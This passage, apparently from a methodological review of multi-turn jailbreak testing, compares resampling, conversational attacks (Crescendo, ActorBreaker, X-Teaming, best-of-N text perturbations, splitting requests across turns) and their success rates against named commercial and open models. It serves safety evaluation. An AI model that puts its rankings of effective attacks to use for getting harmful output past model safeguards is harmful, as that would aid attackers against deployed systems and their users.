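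The labellers also judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its answer was correct, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This is reasonable for testing whether refusal training held, but it overstates how much real help an attacker received. To test real-world danger, experts would need to check whether the instructions work.

The verdict can also depend on how much of the conversation the judge considers. Singhania and colleagues' judge assessed the latest reply. When training their defence, Ma and colleagues gave the judge the whole conversation but asked it only whether the final reply substantively fulfilled a harmful request. Either method could miss the restaurant assistant giving away its recipe one ingredient per turn.

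Checking for refusals is an imperfect way to judge replies. Singhania and colleagues found that a rule-based detector couldn't handle replies that open with a refusal and then give unsafe content, so they used a language model instead. In their tests, 99 percent of the replies it labeled as refusals were refusals, but it missed 16 percent of all refusals.

Conversations can also drift away from the original request. In the HARM experiments, an attacker based on GPT-3.5 often changed the subject when the target refused. How drift affects the measured success rate depends on what the judge checks. The judge in the Amazon experiment assessed whether a reply was unsafe and did not require any particular information, so an attacker could still succeed after moving from one forbidden topic to another. In *MT-JailBench*, the judge compares the reply with a specific harmful behaviour, so an unsafe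 answer about something else should count as a failure.

Counting any unsafe reply as a success measures how easily a conversation on a sensitive subject produces one, while requiring a specified result measures whether a determined attacker can obtain it. The first criterion would probably produce higher success rates for the same target, so a gap between two published figures may reflect only the difference in criteria.

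Song and colleagues guard against drift when building their collection of scripted attacks. Software converts the original harmful aim and the generated messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and discards the script if the two are too dissimilar. This helps keep the tester's messages on topic, but the judge must still check whether the target's reply answers the original request.

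Some prompts used to test models aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found questions about how to use adult dating apps. Of ten prompts in the category of political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A judge that checks only for compliance will count a helpful answer to a harmless question as a successful attack. The same error could occur when a conversation drifts from a dangerous request to a related harmless one.

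### What a multi-turn result should state

Ulurmak and Kurban propose that every multi-turn test report four things:

- the maximum number of turns;
- whether the attacker can see hidden policy signals from the system;
- whether the conversation state is reset between trials;
- whether one harmful reply is enough for success, or the target has to complete a harmful task.

The second item matters because an attacker that learns why a filter blocked a message can adjust the next one more precisely than an ordinary user could. Resetting the state makes it possible to distinguish resampling from further pressure in the same conversation.

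For safety tests in general, Ulurmak and Kurban also ask testers to report the budget, the stopping rule, how they treated partial compliance, details of the judge, and the exact system tested. Testers should choose the budget beforehand and report results at several budgets, since otherwise they could pick the budget that suits their argument.

Singhania and colleagues' paper does fairly well on the four multi-turn items, but it gives no error rates for Claude, so a reader can't estimate how much judge error contributed to the rise. A reader also can't calculate a final-turn or per-reply rate from the cumulative figures.

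Publishing the verdict on every reply, in a grid like the one above, would solve the second problem with almost no extra work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records. If researchers also published the replies, others could apply a better judge to old conversations, although they could not continue attacks that the original judge had ended too soon.

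## Whether the conversation or the extra attempts explain the rise

A five-turn test gives the tester five chances to get an unsafe reply, while a single-turn test gives only one. Part of the rise from 21 to 36 percent in the Amazon experiment might therefore have appeared even if each message had been sent in a new conversation. The best remedy depends on the cause. If conversation itself weakens refusal, training on longer dialogues should help. If the rise comes mostly from extra attempts on a model that sometimes fails to refuse, developers would gain more from making refusals consistent across attempts or limiting how often a user can repeat a request.

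### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Resampling gives the tester a fresh conversation for every try. If every try succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of the others, all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.21$ and $k = 5$, this is $1 - 0.79^5$, or 69 percent. Singhania and colleagues measured 36 percent, just over half that, so on this calculation five turns of conversation did much worse than five fresh tries would have.

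The calculation assumes that every request has the same 21 percent chance of success. Real test sets mix requests that a target almost always refuses with others that it often answers. Suppose that 36.5 percent of the requests succeed 57.5 percent of the time and the rest never succeed. The rates for one try and for five are then

$$0.365 \times 0.575 \approx 21\% \qquad\qquad 0.365 \times \big(1 - 0.425^5\big) \approx 36\%$$

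The numbers in this illustration were picked to fit, so they can't be used to estimate how hard the Amazon requests were. But the illustration shows that a rise from 21 to 36 percent can't by itself prove a conversational effect, because a target with no memory could produce the same figures.

An average chance of 21 percent per try is compatible with any five-try rate from 21 to 69 percent. The rate stays at 21 percent if the target always answers about a fifth of the requests and never answers the others, because repetition then adds nothing. It reaches 69 percent only if every request has the same 21 percent chance on each try. Unequal chances always lower the total, because some of the extra tries go to requests that already succeed often. Repeated tries at the opening message could therefore explain the whole rise unless the five-turn result exceeds 69 percent.

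Even very large rises can fall short of this ceiling. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that single-turn attacks succeed 35 percent of the time and five-turn attacks 86 percent, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and defences that erode as the conversation goes on. Five independent attempts, each with a 35 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time. Since the requests were surely not all equally hard, conversation or adaptation probably contributed, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to show it.

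The shape of the curve doesn't settle the matter either. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a standard way to model how a probability varies from case to case. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the requests follow this distribution, the expected success rate within $k$ independent tries is

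$$1 - \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.14$ and $\beta = 0.53$ gives 21 percent for one try, then 28, 31, 34 and 36 percent for two to five. The estimates given earlier for the Amazon experiment were about 27 percent after two turns, 34 after four and 36 after five. The parameters were chosen to fit only the first and last figures, but the ones in between also come close. Resampling produces a fast early rise followed by a long, slow one when some requests are much harder than others.

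### How much fresh tries add in practice

The success rate for a single try is a poor guide to how much repetition will add. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models and drew 49 replies per prompt at each of many settings, including different temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The success rate for one try stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, yet the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed, but they gave a small chance to others that had practically none, and a small chance on each try can make at least one success in 49 likely.

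In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies from Llama 2 7B for each of 160 plain prompts at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31 percent for the same prompts and model with one try each. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study reached 88 percent with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60. The two studies used different judges, and some of the prompts were harmless, so 83 percent is a poor measure of danger. Still, the result makes repeating a plain prompt a serious rival to elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers who report a new attack's best result from many tries to show that it beats plain resampling. The same demand seems reasonable for multi-turn attacks.

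Repetition is weaker when the target's replies hardly vary. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that a best-of-$N$ result is meaningful only if the $N$ tries differ, either because the prompt changes or because the target or its defence behaves randomly. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, compared these two sources of variation. They sent 159 harmful requests to commercial models up to 500 times each, sometimes word for word and sometimes with small random surface changes. After 500 tries on three models, the altered requests had success rates of 24, 56 and 68 percent, which were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rates for the unaltered ones (about 7, 2.5 and 19 percent). At temperature zero, where the target nearly always gives the same reply, repetition added almost nothing.

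Resending the same prompt can be a weak control for the number of attempts. In a five-turn conversation, the tester sends five different messages, and one of them might expose a weakness simply because they vary, even if the target saw each message without the earlier turns. A fair comparison needs separate single-prompt attempts that vary as much as the messages in the conversation do.

With 10,000 altered copies of each request, Hughes and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fail on 78 percent of requests, compared with 0.6 percent when each was asked once. The same method succeeded on 52 percent of requests against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. Bullwinkel and colleagues got a similar 54 percent against that defence using Crescendo conversations, while its developers had reported only 3.8 percent for single-turn attacks. Repeated single prompts can therefore defeat the defence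 about as often as conversations do. Crescendo needed far fewer messages, but it used an attacker model that read every reply.

#### Requests that always get the same answer

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models change their decision when the same harmful request is repeated. Larsen sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A judge sorted the replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, 72 to 82 percent of the requests got the same decision all 20 times. This supports the assumption behind the mixed case above, that most requests almost always get the same result and repetition changes it for a minority.

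Larsen's figures also limit how much resampling could add for one of the Amazon targets, Llama 3.1 8B. At the highest temperature he tested, the model changed its decision at least once in five tries on 23.6 percent of requests. If at least one of the five tries succeeds, and each is equally likely to succeed, the first fails at most four times out of five. Going from one try to five could therefore add at most $0.8 \times 23.6$, or 19 points. In the Amazon experiment, the same model's failure rate rose by 14 points over five turns of English, so resampling could account for the entire rise. However, the true gain from resampling could be much smaller than 19 points, because the two experiments used different requests and a change from refusal to a partial answer might not count as a success.

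The gain from repetition also depends on the topic. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same decision fewer than 16 times out of 20 on 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text, but on none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Repetition can raise the score more on a test set with many borderline topics.

#### Rerunning whole conversations

The most direct comparison comes from the tests behind *MultiBreak*. Song and colleagues ran scripted conversations up to ten times on each target, using their own collection and four older ones, CoSafe, RedQueen, SafeDialBench and MHJ. Every run started afresh, so the target remembered nothing from the previous one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard as the judge, along with the five-run rate that the simple formula predicts if all scripts are equally hard:

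| Collection | One run | Five runs | Ten runs | Five runs if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 6.3% | 16.9% | 23.8% | 27.8% |
| RedQueen | 7.0% | 21.2% | 33.6% | 30.4% |
| SafeDialBench | 11.8% | 26.7% | 35.3% | 46.6% |
| MHJ | 48.8% | 71.9% | 77.5% | 96.5% |
| MultiBreak | 68.2% | 91.3% | 93.8% | 99.7% |

All the measured five-run rates fall below the prediction, as expected if some scripts are harder than others. The rate on SafeDialBench rose from 12 to 27 percent over five separate runs. In the Amazon experiment, the same model's rate rose from 13 to 27 percent over five turns of one conversation. The close match is a coincidence, since the prompts and judges differed and each of Song and colleagues' runs was a whole conversation. Still, the SafeDialBench result shows that a 15-point gain is unremarkable for five independent chances.

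Some of the gain may come from judge error, because wrong flags add up over reruns as they do over turns. Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 93 percent of a sample of this model's replies and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the harmless ones. If those errors were independent, they could account for as much as 8 of SafeDialBench's 15 points. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the same judge wrongly flagged 60 percent of harmless replies, which makes the rerun results for that model hard to use.

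Repeated runs can also change which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to the text with a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model succeeded more often on the first try, but random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, random changes had succeeded on 93 percent of requests and the trained model on 75 percent.

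Few studies can run 1,000 tries per request, and extrapolating from fewer is risky. When Feng and colleagues applied the simple formula to each request's success rate over 100 tries, their predictions missed the actual 1,000-try rate by 12 points on average. The formula gives a request with no successes in 100 tries a zero probability of ever succeeding, although it may succeed on the 300th. Their Beta model reduced the average error to under two points. In that model, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ tries shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ for large $N$. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow such a clean power law, but it also treats the overall curve as an average over requests with unequal chances of success.

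### What budgets do to multi-turn attacks

Multi-turn attacks also make use of fresh tries. Many of them abandon a failed conversation and start again, so their success rates combine the effect of conversation with the effect of repetition. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by running five attacks with two budgets. In the generous version, each attack kept its original settings and could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target. In the limited version, every attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart. Each attack's own judge decided what counted as a success:

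| Attack | GPT-4o, up to 50 | GPT-4o, at most 10 | GPT-5, up to 50 | GPT-5, at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |

ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes on both targets when it could no longer switch to a new plan after a failure. X-Teaming and Chain of Attack, which also rely on restarting or backtracking, lost much more on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. Retries and restarts seem to matter more when the target is harder to break, presumably because fewer conversations succeed the first time.

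With a smaller budget, Crescendo stayed level on GPT-5 and gained five percentage points on GPT-4o, or about eight of 159 requests. The smaller budget is unlikely to have helped, so the gain is probably chance and gives a rough idea of how much these figures can vary between runs.

Foot-in-the-Door also looks stable, but its own judge was by far the most lenient. Zhang and colleagues then applied both controls at once, keeping the limited budget and requiring all three judges to agree on a success:

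| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

On GPT-4o, Crescendo ranked fourth of the five attacks with the original budgets and judges, but first when both were controlled. Chain of Attack dropped from first to third, and its success rate fell by more than half. Crescendo and X-Teaming are harder to rank against each other, because Crescendo succeeded on 12 more requests than X-Teaming on GPT-4o but 11 fewer on GPT-5, and gaps that small could reverse in another run.

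Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that some recent gains came from a larger search or an easier criterion for success. The figures support this, but all five attacks are conversational. The experiment can't show what conversation itself contributed because it had no control in which an attacker used its ten exchanges for ten separate prompts.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, did include single-turn attacks. They ran AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method that searches for effective single prompts, and several multi-turn attacks on the same requests with the same judge. ActorAttack is another name for ActorBreaker. On 159 HarmBench requests, the success rates were:

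| Attack | Format | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | single prompt | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
| Crescendo | conversation | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | conversation | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| ActorAttack | conversation | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, the single-turn method, did best on two of the three targets but almost always failed on the third, GPT-oss-20b. A tester who relied on it would have rated GPT-oss-20b nearly safe, even though ActorAttack's results make that model look like the weakest of the three. The attacks didn't all send the same number of messages, so the comparison doesn't fully control for extra attempts, but it does suggest that conversational attacks don't have an advantage against every model.

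He and colleagues' own attacker averaged about 85 percent across the three targets and three sets of requests, far better than any attack in the table. It was a small model they had trained to carry out multi-turn attacks against these targets, and it averaged 29 percent before the training. They did not train a single-turn attacker in the same way, so the trained model's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo could come from the training as well as the conversation.

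### The same request in one message and in several

Another way to remove the extra chances is to keep an attack's text the same and change only the number of messages it is split across. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, built a set of disguised harmful requests, because undisguised ones hardly ever worked in either format. They sent each request to the target once as a single message and once in pieces, with the target replying after every piece. Only the last piece completed the request, so the split version had more turns but still only one real chance to succeed.

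The researchers labelled 382 cases by hand, covering eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On average, the single message succeeded 21.0 percent of the time and the version split into turns 24.1 percent. A gap of three percentage points is small for a test of this size. If splitting a request greatly weakened refusal by itself, the gap should have been larger.

The average doesn't show how many requests worked in only one format. Of the requests that succeeded at all on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent worked only when split across messages and 8.3 percent only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful requests worked only as a single message, and none worked only when split. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that protection against one format doesn't guarantee protection against the other.

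They ran each request only once per format, though, and chance alone produces many such mismatches. If a request has a 50 percent chance of success in each format, it will succeed in both a quarter of the time, only as a single message a quarter of the time, and only in the split version another quarter. Two thirds of the successful requests would then work in only one format, even though the format made no difference. The combined 50 percent for Claude 3 Opus is below that two-thirds share.

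The direction of the mismatches is more informative, since chance should produce about as many one way as the other. But the Claude percentages are consistent with only 12 successful requests in total, five of which worked only when split and one only when whole. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that running each request once per format is a limitation, but doubt that chance explains the whole pattern. Running every request 20 times in each format would answer the question.

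Weaker models may have lost track of the pieces. GPT-3.5 understood 25 percent of the single messages and 17 percent of the split ones. Counting only cases where the model understood the request, average success was 28.7 percent for single messages and 36.1 percent for split ones, a 7.4-point gap. This larger gap may partly reflect which cases remained, because the researchers counted every refusal as understood and the filter could keep different requests in each format. The gap would also fit a real conversational effect in models that can follow a long exchange, which today's models do far better than GPT-3.5 could.

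Other studies have merged successful conversations into one message. *M2S* (2025) found that the merged versions can succeed as often as the originals, and Bullwinkel and colleagues got similar results by pasting whole Crescendo conversations into a single user message. If that holds generally, the text that accumulates during a conversation matters more than its division into turns. A single-turn test could then find many of the same failures, but only if its prompts contained that text, which usually has to be produced by holding the conversation first.

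#### *MultiBreak* and the number of turns

Song and colleagues report that success rises with the number of turns. For multi-turn scripts of each length from two to six turns, they had another attacker model, ADV-LLM, write single prompts with the same harmful aims. The scripts succeeded more often than the single prompts, and the gap widened as the scripts got longer. In the five harm categories where single prompts did worst, the six-turn scripts had success rates up to 44.8 percentage points higher.

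This isn't a fair baseline. The multi-turn scripts were in the collection because they had already succeeded against several models, while the single prompts had not been selected this way. The two sets also came from different generators, and ADV-LLM attaches an adversarial ending to a prompt, which is a different kind of attack. Picking the five categories where single prompts did worst exaggerates the contrast further, because some of those categories will have scored low by chance.

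An appendix contains a better test. Song and colleagues took 50 new harmful requests from a public collection and had their trained attacker models extend them into conversations, without first discarding the ones that failed:

| Target | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

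The multi-turn advantage shrinks to between 3 and 13 points. Longer conversations succeeded slightly more often against two targets and less often against Llama 3.1 8B, so the steady increase with length mostly disappears. With 50 single prompts, a rate of 8 percent means four successes, and two or three more would have raised it to 12 or 14 percent.

Even here, the conversations still had one advantage, because the attacker models had trained on successful multi-turn scripts, while the single prompts were plain requests that nobody had tried to strengthen. Turning a request into a conversation of two to six turns added 13 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest difference. Running the SafeDialBench scripts five times instead of once added 15 points on the same model.

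### A test that would separate the two

Extra attempts alone can't explain some existing results. If each turn were just another independent try, the share of unsafe replies would be about the same at every turn, and only the cumulative rate would rise. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical test, and in Sheoran and Hao's test with an adaptive attacker, that share more than doubled between the first turn and the second. The second message or the conversation history made an unsafe reply more likely, but it's unclear which, because the second message was worded differently from the first and might have worked just as well as an opening message.

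To find out, a tester could give the same target, judge and requests to three groups with five messages each:

- In the repeated group, the tester sends the opening message five times, each time in a new conversation.
- In the adaptive group without memory, an attacker model reads each reply and writes a new message, but the target receives every message in a new conversation.
- In the conversation group, the same attacker model works in the same way, and the target receives the full history.

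The gap between the repeated and adaptive groups would measure how much varying and improving the message helps. The gap between the adaptive and conversation groups would measure the effect of the target's memory, which is the conversational effect in the strict sense. The judge scores five replies per request in every group, so wrong flags have the same number of chances to inflate each score. The tester would also need to use the same stopping rule in every group, such as stopping after the first success.

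The adaptive group without memory is essential because adaptation alone can help the attacker, as it did in Wallace and colleagues' prompt-injection tests. Without that group, researchers comparing repetition with conversation would mistake the gain from adaptation for an effect of the target's memory.

In this design, the attacker in the adaptive group would have to write self-contained messages, because a request such as "expand on the third point" makes no sense in a new conversation. These messages may differ from those it would write in a conversation. A second experiment could avoid this problem by using the same final message, taken from a recorded conversation, in every condition. The tester would send it with the full history, with the relevant text merged into one message, and with no history, drawing many replies in each condition.

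He and colleagues ran a version of this second experiment. They removed one earlier turn at a time from successful conversations, kept the final message and drew a new reply. The new reply was safe in 47.1 percent of cases, and they counted the removed turn in those cases as critical to the attack. In the other 52.9 percent the reply was still unsafe, so they counted the removed turn as redundant.

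The 47.1 percent probably overstates how many turns were critical, because a new reply can be safe by chance. When Hughes and colleagues resent unchanged prompts that had already succeeded once, only about 20 percent of the new replies were harmful. Those prompts had been selected from among many failed attempts, so lucky successes were especially common, but any experiment that starts from successes has the same problem to some degree. The main text of He and colleagues' paper doesn't describe a control that generated new replies to the complete conversations. If, say, 30 percent of such replies were also safe, removing a turn would account for only 17 of the 47 points.

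Every condition therefore needs many draws per request. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives a formula that uses them efficiently. If $s$ of $M$ stored tries at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{M-s}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

For a request that succeeded in 3 of 20 tries, the five-try rate is 60 percent. Averaging this rate over all requests gives the resampling rate without assuming that the requests are equally hard. The same 20 tries give the rate for any smaller number of tries.

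The conversation group might well do worse than the repeated group on some requests. In the Amazon experiment, conversations that opened with a refusal seldom produced an unsafe reply later, and a fresh conversation would have removed the refusal from the target's context. The effect of a refusal varies by model. In He and colleagues' tests, attacks often recovered from an early refusal by Qwen 2.5 7B but rarely from one by GPT-oss-20b. A tester with five messages might therefore do best to start again after a refusal and continue after a partly helpful answer. A test that requires all five messages to be in one conversation doesn't allow restarts, so it can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve, even if part of the rise it measures comes from extra chances.

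## Single-turn and multi-turn results for recent models

Most of the controlled experiments described so far used older or smaller models. For recent commercial ones, much of the paired evidence comes from Cisco. In their May 2026 report, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, which makes 30,090 in total. The 15 models also faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks, which the report groups into 1,456 conversations. These are the attack success rates (ASR) for nine of the models:

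| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
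| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

### How the ranking changed

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning differed by only two failures out of 2,006 single prompts, but by 80 percentage points in the multi-turn test. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn failure rate of the 15 models and the lowest multi-turn failure rate. A buyer who saw only the single-turn scores would have had no reason to choose it over Grok, and would have chosen Gemini 3 Pro over both.

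In this group of models, a very low single-turn failure rate went with a fairly low multi-turn rate. Seven models failed on fewer than 5 percent of single prompts (the five Claude models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), and all seven stayed below 25 percent in the multi-turn test. Higher single-turn rates predicted very little. The six models that failed on 18 percent or more of single prompts had multi-turn failure rates ranging from 8 to 88 percent.

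GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's fourfold, although Gemini 3 Pro's rose by far more percentage points. Extra attempts could account for part of these rises. For example, if each try had a 2.19 percent chance of success, at least one of five independent tries would succeed up to 10.5 percent of the time, which is close to Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate.

Small differences in the ranking are unreliable because each model faced about 466 attacks, which gives a margin of error of roughly two to five points each way. Eight of the 15 models had multi-turn rates between 7.89 and 16.20 percent, so the order within that group is uncertain. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the margin is calculated as if the attacks were independent, when several attacks on each model share a subject.

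GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, the cheaper versions of GPT-5.4, failed on 12.18 and 12.61 percent of multi-turn attacks, about half the rate of the full model. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and Conley and Chang don't explain it. The smaller models may have received different safety training, or they may have been worse at following a long conversation to its harmful end.

### The Amazon reversals

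The three Amazon models' multi-turn rates were 26 to 35 points lower than their single-turn rates, so the tests must differ in their requests, opening messages or way of counting. If the tests had used the same opening messages and a cumulative count, the multi-turn rate could not have been lower. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that conversation made the models safer.

The single-turn and multi-turn tests almost certainly open with different messages. Cisco's public leaderboard lists 55 procedures for single prompts, and only one is a direct question. The others disguise or reframe a request, for example by encoding it, paraphrasing it or presenting it under a false identity. Conley and Chang found that the most effective procedure succeeded 37.50 percent of the time across the 15 models. The multi-turn attacks use five conversational strategies, including gradual escalation,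 role-play and splitting a task into parts.

The Amazon models may be weak against disguised single prompts and fairly resistant to gradual persuasion. If so, the reversals would be due more to the type of attack than to the number of turns. The Cisco single-turn test would also be a much tougher baseline than the ordinary first messages in Singhania and colleagues' experiment.

### Reasoning on and off

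Grok 4.1 Fast is available with or without a reasoning step before each reply. With reasoning on, its multi-turn rate was 45 points lower and its single-turn rate 10 points lower. The same tests were used for both versions, so this comparison avoids most of the problems with comparing single-turn and multi-turn rates.

The result agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning helped models recognise a harmful aim scattered across a text, but it concerns only one pair of settings from one developer. Even with reasoning, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn failure rate of the 15 models. Cisco recommends that developers publish how such settings affect safety, which seems sensible when one setting can change the failure rate this much. Without that information, a company that turns reasoning off to save money or time may not realise that it has also changed the model's safety.

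### What the Cisco design can support

Conley and Chang don't state that the single-turn and multi-turn tests use the same requests, and the available evidence suggests they don't. Cisco's leaderboard sorts multi-turn attacks into 96 categories, such as bank fraud and organ trafficking, and single prompts into 21 content types, such as hallucination and "specialized advice". Even where the subjects overlap, nothing indicates that any request appears in both tests.

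The difference between a model's single-turn and multi-turn failure rates therefore can't measure how much conversation raises that model's failure rate. Comparisons between models are safer because all 15 faced the same prompt banks. It is reasonable to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.4 on Cisco's multi-turn test, but not that conversation raised Gemini's failure rate by 55 points.

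#### What counts as an attack

It is also unclear what the report counts as one attack. There were about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so an attack could be a single exchange in a conversation of about five turns, or a complete attempt of several turns, with "conversation" meaning a group of attempts on one subject.

The numbers fit the second reading better. Cisco's 96 categories and five strategies make 480 combinations, close to the 466 attacks per model, and each model has about 97 conversations, close to the number of categories. The report also defines a multi-turn attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which rules out a single exchange. But it says the success labels belong to individual attacker-response records, which sounds more like single exchanges.

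The choice makes a large difference to the Amazon results. If an attack is a whole attempt, Nova 2 Lite failed in 7.89 percent of attempts. If it is a single exchange, 7.89 percent of replies were unsafe, and the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply could be as high as

$$4.8 \times 7.89\% \approx 38\%$$

That would be slightly above its single-turn rate of 34 percent, so the reversal would disappear. The same calculation could also remove the other two reversals. A definition from Cisco would resolve the question.

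#### Judging, selection and filters

Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing dataset without rejudging the replies. Their report treats the mix of automated and human review as out of scope. Earlier evidence showed that two judges can give very different success rates for the same conversations, so the absolute rates are hard to interpret without knowing how this judge performs.

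The team also chose prompts partly for their high success rates and deliberately made some sensitive subjects difficult. The rates therefore don't estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful replies, as Conley and Chang acknowledge. If the team selected single prompts more strictly than multi-turn requests, that alone would raise single-turn rates relative to multi-turn rates.

Results for individual subjects are even less reliable. Across all models, attacks about murder succeeded 61.33 percent of the time and those about bomb threats only 3.70 percent. But the murder category has just 75 attacks, five per model, so one more success changes a model's rate by 20 points. Conley and Chang sensibly advise using these figures only to decide what to test next.

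The tests measured models without the system prompts, content filters or custom software of a finished product. A good filter could reduce failures, while a system prompt that encourages role-play might increase them.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its blog post about the study, Cisco argues that if no model is safe under repeated attack, protection has to move outside the model, into filters, monitoring and red-teaming, and then mentions AI Defense, its product for this purpose. That interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Cisco published the Amazon reversals even though they complicate its argument that single-turn tests understate risk. But an outside group would need the prompts and conversations to check the results.

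Conley and Chang propose that companies manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule selects eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but it would exclude a model with similarly high rates on both tests. The two tests also probably use different requests, so a 15-point gap has no fixed meaning. Separate limits for each rate would be easier to defend.

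### Eight open-weight models

Cisco had run a similar comparison six months earlier on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, reported these success rates:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Multi-turn divided by single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
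| Qwen 3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

The rate rose for every model, whereas at Amazon it sometimes fell. The average rose from 13 to 64 percent. The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the increase in its figures ranges from 1.7 to 8.5 times.

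This paper explains its design more clearly than the later one. Each model received 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from a proprietary database. For the multi-turn test, the researchers defined 96 malicious aims and applied five strategies to each, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. A conversation counted as a success if it achieved the aim. The paper reports 499 conversations across all models, but applying five strategies to 96 aims takes 480 conversations for one model. The 499 is probably the number per model, since the published percentages could not all come from 499 conversations split among the models.

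The requests for the single-turn and multi-turn tests also came from different sources in this study. The study did not control for extra attempts, though Chang and colleagues list sending each single prompt three to five times as future work.

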